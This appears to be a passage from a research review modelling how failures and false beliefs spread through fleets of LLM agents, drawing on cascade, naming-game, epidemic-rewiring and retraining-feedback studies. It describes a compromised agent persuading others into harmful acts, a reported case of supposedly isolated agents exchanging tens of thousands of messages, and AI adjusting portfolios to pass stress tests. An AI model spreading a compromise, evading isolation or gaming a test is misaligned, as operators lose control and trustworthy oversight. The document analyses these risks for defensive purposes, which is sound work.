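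They then put 30 agents on networks with an average of six links each, seeded 12% of them with a borderline claim and ran 100 cascades on each type of network. On average, 67% of agents ended up with the claim on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. With Mistral the figures were 83% and 65%. This agrees with Centola's experiment on people and with the conditions under which Wan and colleagues found that clustering helps.

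The size of the effect is hard to generalize to other networks. With only thirty agents, even the random network had a clustering of 0.20, against 0.60 for the clustered one. In a random network of 10,000 agents, clustering would be almost zero. Banerjee and Moghaddas also rescaled the number of believers among each agent's contacts to a number out of ten, so an agent with three believers among six contacts read that five of its ten peers believed. This assumes that only the share of believers matters, which was not true of Mistral in Baumann and Starnini's experiment.

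To find out whether a consensus would last, Banerjee and Moghaddas also measured how often agents that already held a belief kept it. They then gradually raised the share of permanent believers in the network to 40% and lowered it back to zero. Agents needed considerable pressure to accept an implausible claim, but once all of them had accepted it, they kept believing it even after no permanent believers remained. The gap between the rising and falling phases was widest for the least plausible claim. Watts's assumption that active nodes stay active is nearly correct for these agents.

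This is good evidence that agreement among such agents persists after its promoters leave. It is much weaker evidence that false beliefs resist correction, because nobody in the simulation tried to correct them. At full agreement, each agent read in its prompt that all ten of its peers still accepted the claim, and no agent ever learned the actual temperature. An agent that could check the temperature might drop the claim at once.

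### The position of committed agents

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied how a minority can overturn a convention. Their agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents each choose one of two words and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five exchanges. Although the game rewards agreement only between pairs, whole populations usually settle on one word.

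Here the measured response depends on memory instead of on the number of contacts. With two words and up to five remembered exchanges, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. Ariel Flint and colleagues had earlier measured how likely each of four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) was to choose each word given each memory, and found that these probabilities closely reproduced the behaviour of live models. Passaro and colleagues could therefore simulate up to 100,000 agents without querying a model.

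Their test of robustness began with 10,000 agents that had settled on one word. They replaced some of these with committed agents, which always say the other word, and looked for the critical mass, here the smallest share of committed agents that tips the population in at least half of the runs. On a scale-free network with *γ* = 2.5, the median over all models and word pairs depended strongly on where the committed agents sat:

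| Position of committed agents | Median critical mass | Number of agents | Their share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 260 | about 16% |
| Random nodes | 16% | 1,600 | 16% |
| Low-degree nodes | 35% | 3,490 | about 16% |

The last column follows from the network's degree distribution. In the basic version of the game, each conversation uses a randomly chosen link, so an agent's share of link ends is also its share of the places in conversations. The typical population therefore tips when committed agents hold about a sixth of those places, whichever nodes they occupy. In a network with much smaller hubs, the three medians are 6%, 13% and 15% of agents, and the same calculation converts each of them to about 13% of link ends.

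If this is right, a hub is dangerous in this game mainly because it has so many exchanges. Limiting how many exchanges each agent can have should then protect a population almost as well as checking the hubs. If every agent started conversations equally often and picked a neighbour at random, the best-connected agents would have about 5 times as many exchanges as the least connected, instead of 13 times as many, and their advantage should shrink.

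The critical mass varied widely around these medians. For some word pairs, Llama abandoned its convention with no committed agents, so there was no real convention to overturn. A few conventions fell only when every agent was committed. A critical mass of 3% is therefore a poor guide to any particular convention.

In a well-mixed population, where any agent can meet any other, all positions are equivalent, so a test there cannot reveal the danger from hubs. It can also overstate robustness when committed agents are placed at random. These are the median critical masses for overturning the word a well-mixed population prefers and the one it does not:

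| Model | Preferred word, four links each | Preferred word, well mixed | Other word, four links each | Other word, well mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Chance clusters of committed agents probably explain much of the difference. If 10% of agents are committed and everyone has four contacts, about 5% of agents have at least two committed contacts and hear the new word in at least half of their conversations. They can switch early and then help to convert others. In a well-mixed population, everyone hears the new word about equally often. However, Llama's preferred word was harder to overturn on the sparse network, so a test in one large group doesn't always overestimate agents' resistance to a new word.

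Network structure sometimes changed the outcome even without an attack. GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" nearly always settled on "she" when well mixed, but usually on "he" when each agent had four contacts. Large populations of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when well mixed, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed contacts.

### Agents compared with people

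*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether AI agents are easier to influence than people, which none of these experiments shows. Five models were given two surveys that people had already taken. One asked 277 people which carbon capture policy they would support, and the other asked 284 people which messaging app they would switch to. Each question offered three options and "none of these", and stated what percentage of the respondent's friends backed or used each option. The prompts asked the models to play the actual respondents, with the same age, gender, education and income.

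Feng and colleagues estimated how much each respondent valued an option's features, the status quo and the support of friends. The threshold is the share of friends at which the option becomes as attractive as the status quo:

*threshold = (value of the status quo − value of the option's features) / value of having all friends adopt*

If the status quo is worth 1 more than an app's features, the threshold is 50% when having all one's friends on the app is worth 2, and 25% when it is worth 4.

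All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both surveys. People's thresholds clustered near zero and near 100%, while most models' thresholds were mostly near zero. For people, friends' views were the least important of the six features of an energy policy, with 13% of the total weight, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5, 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 24% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 12% for GPT-5 mini. Each additional friend's support had a larger positive effect on GPT-5 mini than on people, but friends' views had a slightly smaller share of its total weight because it also reacted more strongly to other features.

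Feng and colleagues then simulated threshold cascades on friendship networks from 18 American school communities, starting with 1% of the students. When GPT-3.5 agents replaced 20% of the people, energy policies gained 1.14 times as much support and the messaging apps 2.22 times as many users. The simulations used thresholds estimated from survey responses and networks with fixed links, so these figures reflect the effect of lower thresholds only if people and agents behave in a network as they do in a questionnaire. Respondents saw only percentages, so the surveys could not detect an effect of the number of friends.

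The result held for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 when Feng and colleagues shortened the prompt, reordered the options or removed the memory of earlier answers. But a model that plays a respondent may be reproducing and exaggerating what it has learned about how people follow their friends, which is a problem for anyone who uses models to forecast human behaviour. It is less clear that an agent buying software for a company would be influenced as much by how many people use the software.

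### Leading models and real work

None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026. The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters in the studies by Baumann and Starnini and by Banerjee and Moghaddas. Passaro and colleagues' four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the newest model in Feng and colleagues' study came out in 2025. A more capable model may be better at judging whether a claim is true, and so accept fewer false ones. In the energy survey, GPT-5 mini gave friends' views less weight than GPT-3.5 did, which is consistent with this, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about as recent as GPT-5 mini, gave them more than twice as much weight as GPT-5 mini did.

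The instructions may matter as much as the model. Baumann and Starnini asked for engagement, Banerjee and Moghaddas described a person who listens to peers, and the naming game rewards agreement. An agent instructed to check invoices against a ledger has a reason to disagree with its peers. Software settings also change the response. Baumann and Starnini set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.3, while Feng and colleagues used 1. A model that picks yes over no 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so 79% of the time at 0.3.

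In all four studies, agents also choose from a short list, with no documents to read and no tools to check a claim. Agents at work see who sent a message and what arguments it contains, and Baumann and Starnini cite research in which the arguments influenced agents more than the sender's identity did. The numbers from these studies therefore shouldn't be used directly in a model of a company's agents. The company could get numbers for its model by using the same method to test its own agents with realistic messages.

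Many companies would need only a modest number of queries to measure their agents' responses. If no agent reads more than five others, there are 15 combinations of *m* and *k*, and 200 queries for each comes to 3,000 per claim, compared with two million in Baumann and Starnini's experiment. Better models make rarer mistakes, so it takes more queries to tell a safe fleet from an unsafe one. For example, if 100 agents read one agent's output and each accepts a false claim 1% of the time, the branching ratio is 1, but there is a 13% chance that 200 queries would show no acceptances.

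The number of measurements needed grows much faster with memory. Doubling the naming game's memory from five exchanges to ten would increase the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million, and a working agent remembers whole messages rather than choices between two words.

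## Do models with fixed links hold when agents adapt?

Most of the models so far fix the links and rules before a failure starts to spread. In Watts's model, nodes keep the same neighbours throughout, and in Gai and Kapadia's, banks never call in a loan early. AI agents can change what they depend on and how they respond while a cascade is still spreading, so a fixed-link model may describe a network that no longer exists.

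This objection rests on five claims about agents, and each one breaks a different assumption:

| What agents do | Assumption it breaks | How the prediction errs |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute to another tool or model | A failed link leaves a gap | Too much damage from the outage, too little at the fallback |
| Form new links | The map is complete | Too little spread |
| Change their responses under stress | Transmission probabilities and thresholds are constant | Too little damage in bad times |
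| Remember | An active node gets one chance to pass something on | Errors usually die out too soon |
| Undergo retraining or replacement | A node's behaviour stays the same | Too much spread if a clean copy replaces a faulty agent, too little if the new version learned the error |

Because the errors point in both directions, adding a safety margin to a fixed-link prediction would not correct them.

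Rerouting is the easiest adaptation to model if developers have listed the fallbacks. An analyst can then mark a node as needing any one of several suppliers and use a load-shifting model to track the diverted traffic.

New links are harder to model because nobody can list them in advance. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash chose their own connections, and the networks they formed showed preferential attachment, as Hammond and colleagues had feared. The researchers then froze the network and let the agents communicate for five rounds. Falsehoods that began with central agents spread faster and further than those that began at the edge, which often failed to spread. The study is evidence that agents left to themselves build hubs, but its agents could not change their links while the falsehoods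 spread.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A map of their permitted connections would have shown no links between them.

Some links need no messages. In his lecture slides on financial stability, *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) describes trading systems that follow one another through the market. When one withdraws money, prices move, and the others treat the move as information and withdraw too.

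Memory also creates links between agents that never interact directly. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents store unverified claims and later reuse them as premises. An agent may read such a claim weeks after the operator has switched off the agent that wrote it. Memory can also protect an agent, since an agent that remembers which source misled it can ignore that source next time.

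### Cutting off infected contacts

People avoid the sick, so epidemiologists have studied this problem for two decades. *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius, 2006) analysed a model that a 2023 review, *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, calls the first and perhaps simplest of its kind.

At each step, the infection crosses each link between an infected and a healthy node with probability *p*. An infected node recovers with probability *r* and can then be infected again. A healthy node cuts each link to an infected node with probability *w* and links to a randomly chosen healthy node instead, so the total number of links never changes.

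Without rewiring, a node with *c* links stays infected for an average of 1/*r* steps and infects about *pc/r* others. An outbreak can therefore start only if *p* exceeds *r/c*. With *r* = 0.002 and *c* = 20, this threshold is 0.0001.

With rewiring, an infected node has only *c e^(−wt)* links left after *t* steps. Averaging this over 1/*r* steps gives a new threshold:

*p\* = w / [c (1 − e^(−w/r))]*

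If *w* = 0.3, the exponential term is practically zero, so *p\** is 0.3/20, or 0.015, which is 150 times the threshold without rewiring. Each infection still lasts 500 steps on average, but a link to an infected node lasts only about three.

The formula treats every infection as lasting exactly 1/*r* steps, although recovery is random and some infections last much longer. Averaging over all possible lengths gives *p\* = (w + r)/c*, which also follows from Gross and colleagues' own differential equations. In this example, it gives 0.0151, a trivial difference from the published formula, but the difference matters more when rewiring is slow. If *w* equals *r*, the published formula puts the threshold about a fifth too low.

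An outbreak that has already spread is a different matter. If *s* is the share of healthy nodes, Gross and colleagues' equations hold an outbreak steady when

*p = (ws + r/s) / (c − 1 + s)*

At *s* = 1 this is the threshold for a new outbreak, but smaller values of *p* also have a solution with few healthy nodes. At *p* = 0.008, about half the threshold, a new infection dies out, while an established outbreak keeps about 99% of nodes infected, the same share as on a fixed network. The established outbreak ends only when *p* falls to roughly 0.004. It persists because healthy nodes link to one another, so the few that remain form a dense cluster, and an infection that gets in can reach many of them at once.

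Rewiring still makes established outbreaks easier to end, since on the fixed network they persist until *p* falls to 0.0001. But it opens a gap, absent on the fixed network, between the conditions for starting an outbreak and those for ending one. An operator who had watched small errors fade could wrongly conclude that a widespread one would fade too. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents' beliefs persist on networks with fixed links, and this persistence could widen the gap further. They suggest protecting agents by installing prior beliefs in advance.

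Other researchers have confirmed the main result. *Simulation algorithms for Markovian and non-Markovian epidemics* (2023) reports thresholds close to those of Gross and colleagues. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), the result also holds when healthy nodes choose new contacts without knowing whether those contacts are infected.

Healthy nodes must know which of their current contacts are infected, so *Controlling contagious processes on temporal networks via adaptive rewiring* (2015) includes the time it takes to detect an infection. This delay can matter more than the speed of rewiring. At *p* = 0.015, an infected node with 20 links that goes undetected for ten steps will infect nearly three others on average before its neighbours cut any links.

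Agents notice a dead tool at once and can switch to another, but they may never notice a false claim. Fixed-link models therefore probably overstate the spread of outages more than the spread of false output. *Adaptive hypergraphs and the characteristic scale of higher-order contagions* (2023) similarly finds, in a model of contagion within groups, that agents can avoid contagion while staying connected if they rewire quickly and accurately.

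Agents may also rewire in ways that don't help. In the simulations in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026), agents sometimes replaced a dissimilar neighbour with a more similar one, which produced tighter clusters of opinion than random rewiring did. An AI agent that prefers sources that agree with it would similarly lose the contacts most likely to correct it.

### Agents that respond to one another

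Nagaraj and Lee, whose theorems about shared shocks and isolated blocks assume that agents ignore one another, drop that assumption in a later part of their paper. Agent *k* now loses

*Lₖ = aₖJ + λL̄₋ₖ + ξₖ*

As before, *J* is the shared shock and *ξₖ* is the agent's own loss. The new term is the average loss of all the other agents, *L̄₋ₖ*, multiplied by *λ*, the share of it that agent *k* takes on. Averaging over the fleet puts the average loss on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives

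*average loss = (J + average own loss) / (1 − λ)*

when the average exposure to the shock is 1. Each agent's loss raises the others' losses, which raise its own again, so the total is 1 + *λ* + *λ²* + … times the original. With *λ* = 0.5, the loss doubles. In the earlier example, where a shared shock had a 1% chance of costing each agent 1, the average over the worst 5% of cases rises from 0.20 to 0.40.

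Nagaraj and Lee note that a constant *λ* only amplifies losses. Without a shared shock, the agents' individual losses average out in a large fleet before the multiplier acts on them, so the fleet loses more on average, but its worst cases are no worse than its average.

This changes if agents rely more on one another under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model, and damage starts only from the agents' own losses, which average 0.15 per agent. If *λ* is 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 during stress, the fleet's average loss rises from 0.17 to 0.38 during stress. If stress occurs 3% of the time, the worst 5% of cases average 0.29, against 0.17 over all cases, however large the fleet is. Using many different models doesn't remove this risk, because stress changes how all the agents behave at once. The agents therefore still share an exposure, even though stress causes them no direct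 losses.

The idea that AI agents defer more under stress is a conjecture, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. They cite Hansen and Lee (2025), who repeated a study of herding among financial professionals, using language models as the participants. The models followed their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Models told to maximise profit did begin to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so *λ* depends partly on what operators tell their agents to do. Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating the experiment under time pressure or with conflicting information, which would measure *λ* under stress directly.

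Danielsson gives a reason to expect behaviour to change in a crisis, at least in finance. Banks maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care about survival on the remaining day. Any response measured on ordinary days would then be wrong in a crisis, when it matters most.

Dividing the fleet into groups that respond only to their own members helps, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of groups. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the gap between the worst cases and the average falls from 0.12 with one group to 0.02 with 16 and 0.01 with 64. The benefit also requires each group to come under stress independently, which is unlikely in a market-wide panic.

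### Persuasion as a second route

A compromised agent can also ask another agent to do something harmful and supply a plausible reason. The second agent then acts with its own legitimate permissions, so isolating its passwords and tools does not help. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to their contagion model. If a compromised agent can address *c′* others and each accepts with probability *q′*, the branching ratio becomes

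*cq + c′q′*

Suppose the technical links alone give a ratio of 0.8, which is too low for a large outbreak. If persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. An operator who checked only the technical links would judge the fleet safe.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that technical blocks no longer cap an outbreak if persuasion alone has a ratio above 1. Their model implies that a much lower ratio is enough. Suppose the technical ratio is 2 and an operator divides the fleet into four blocks that keep their density, which caps a purely technical outbreak at 20% of the fleet. If every ten compromised agents persuade one other, anywhere in the fleet, the total ratio is 2.1 and the outbreak reaches about 82%. Persuasion carries it into each block, and technical links spread it within the block.

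This result assumes that an agent talked into a harmful act can also spread the compromise through technical links. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the outbreak stays close to the cap, at about 22%. Nagaraj and Lee think agents that share a workspace can usually do both, because the harmful act is often to write something that others will read.

Their proposed remedies change the agents instead of the network. Agents should be able to distinguish their own operator's instructions from text that came through another agent, and a request from another agent should not carry the operator's authority. An operator can also limit which agents can message which others.

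### Training on what it has influenced

Retraining changes the nodes themselves. In a model from July 2026, Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, an AI system learns from information that it has already influenced. Let *e* be the average error in what people believe and *q* the error in the AI's output. In the next period they become

*e′ = me + bq* and *q′ = γq + (1 − γ)e*

where *m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α* and *b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)*. Here *μ* is the share of people's information that comes from AI, *δ* the share of errors that people catch or forget, and *α* how strongly the social network amplifies errors. A filter removes a share *κ* of the AI's errors, and *γ* is the weight that retraining gives to older data. Errors grow without limit if *m + b* exceeds 1 and die out if it is less than 1.

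Bos and Bosi conclude that, when a society would be stable without AI, heavier use of AI requires more filtering. Their formula doesn't support this. Without AI, errors die out if *α*(1 − *δ*) is less than 1. If that holds, *m + b* with AI and no filter is also less than 1, because it equals (1 − *δ*) times a weighted average of *α* and 1. The formula then gives a negative amount of required filtering, so no filtering is needed.

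In this case, retraining makes errors last longer. If people catch 10% of errors each period and the network neither amplifies nor weakens them, errors halve in about 7 periods without AI. If half of people's information comes from an unfiltered AI system that gives a weight of 0.9 to older data, errors take about 44 periods to halve, because the AI keeps putting old errors back into circulation. Bos and Bosi contrast their model with static ones, in which a single shock spreads and dies out. A static model would miss this delay, but their model also holds fixed how much attention people pay to one another.

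### When a ranking is enough

A fixed-link model may be good enough for choosing which few nodes to protect, even if its forecast of a cascade's size is inaccurate, as long as adaptation doesn't change how the nodes rank. Bos and Bosi's model supports this. In it, filtering the most central nodes reduces risk more than spreading the same effort evenly, even with retraining.

But the order can change. In Gross and colleagues' simulations, rewiring created new hubs and linked well-connected nodes to one another. They warn that this could make vaccinating hubs less effective. Nodes also gained and lost many links over time, so a list of hubs would soon be out of date. A foundation model that runs most of a fleet will probably still be its largest hub next week, but an agent that many others are reading today may not still be a hub.

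Owners of important nodes can also protect them better. In simulations in *Network centrality drives optimal protection investment against systemic risk propagation* (Park, 2026), more central nodes came to invest more in protection, but only when nodes could remember and copy successful strategies well enough. In other settings, central nodes sometimes invested less. Where central nodes are better protected, a map that showed only links would overstate the danger from them.

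Bank stress tests face the same objection, because banks know the rules and change what they hold. Danielsson warns that AI could adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test without reducing its underlying risk. A stress test can still show how much a bank would lose on the portfolio it held that day, and a map of agents can be useful in the same way. But the map can be out of date within minutes if an agent adds a tool. Operators can redraw it often if they have records. Xie and colleagues build their network from logs of the text that agents pass to each other, which leaves out any channel that nobody logs.

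### A test of timescales

A fixed map is also good enough if the cascade is over before the links can change. Whether this is true depends on two times that an operator can estimate. Let *g* be the average time between an agent's failure and the failures it directly causes. With a branching ratio *R* above 1, a cascade from one agent needs roughly

*g × ln N / ln R*

to reach a large part of a fleet of *N* agents. The other time is how long agents or their operators need to notice the problem and change something. With 10,000 agents and a ratio of 2, the cascade takes about 13 rounds:

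| How often agents read one another | Length of the cascade | Operators who need two hours | Monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 13 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Every hour | 13 hours | Act during the cascade | Too late |
| Every week | 13 weeks | Act before the next reading | Happens during the cascade |

If adaptation comes too late to affect the cascade, the analyst can ignore it. If it comes before the next reading, the analyst can include it in each node's rules, for example by lowering the probability that an error crosses a link. Only adaptation during the cascade requires a model in which links or responses change over time.

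The test has to cover each kind of adaptation separately, because a cascade can be too fast for people to respond to but slow enough for software to. In Danielsson's rough timeline for a financial crisis, AI agents react within milliseconds or seconds, withdrawals take minutes to hours, and the official response takes days to weeks. A model with fixed links might be adequate for judging whether officials could step in, but not for predicting what the agents do in the meantime.

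The survey *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021) cautions that spread and links often change at similar speeds, so treating them separately is unrealistic. The problem is worst near the threshold, where cascades spread slowly. With a branching ratio of 1.1 instead of 2, the cascade takes about 97 rounds instead of 13. If agents read one another every minute, that is over an hour and a half, so operators who usually take two hours to respond might sometimes catch it. *Transition from time-variant to static networks* (2023) calculates how long links must stay unchanged for a fixed network to be a good approximation in one epidemic model. The required time depends almost entirely on the model's version of the branching ratio and is long near the threshold. Fixed-link models are therefore least reliable for fleets near the threshold, whose safety is also the hardest to judge.
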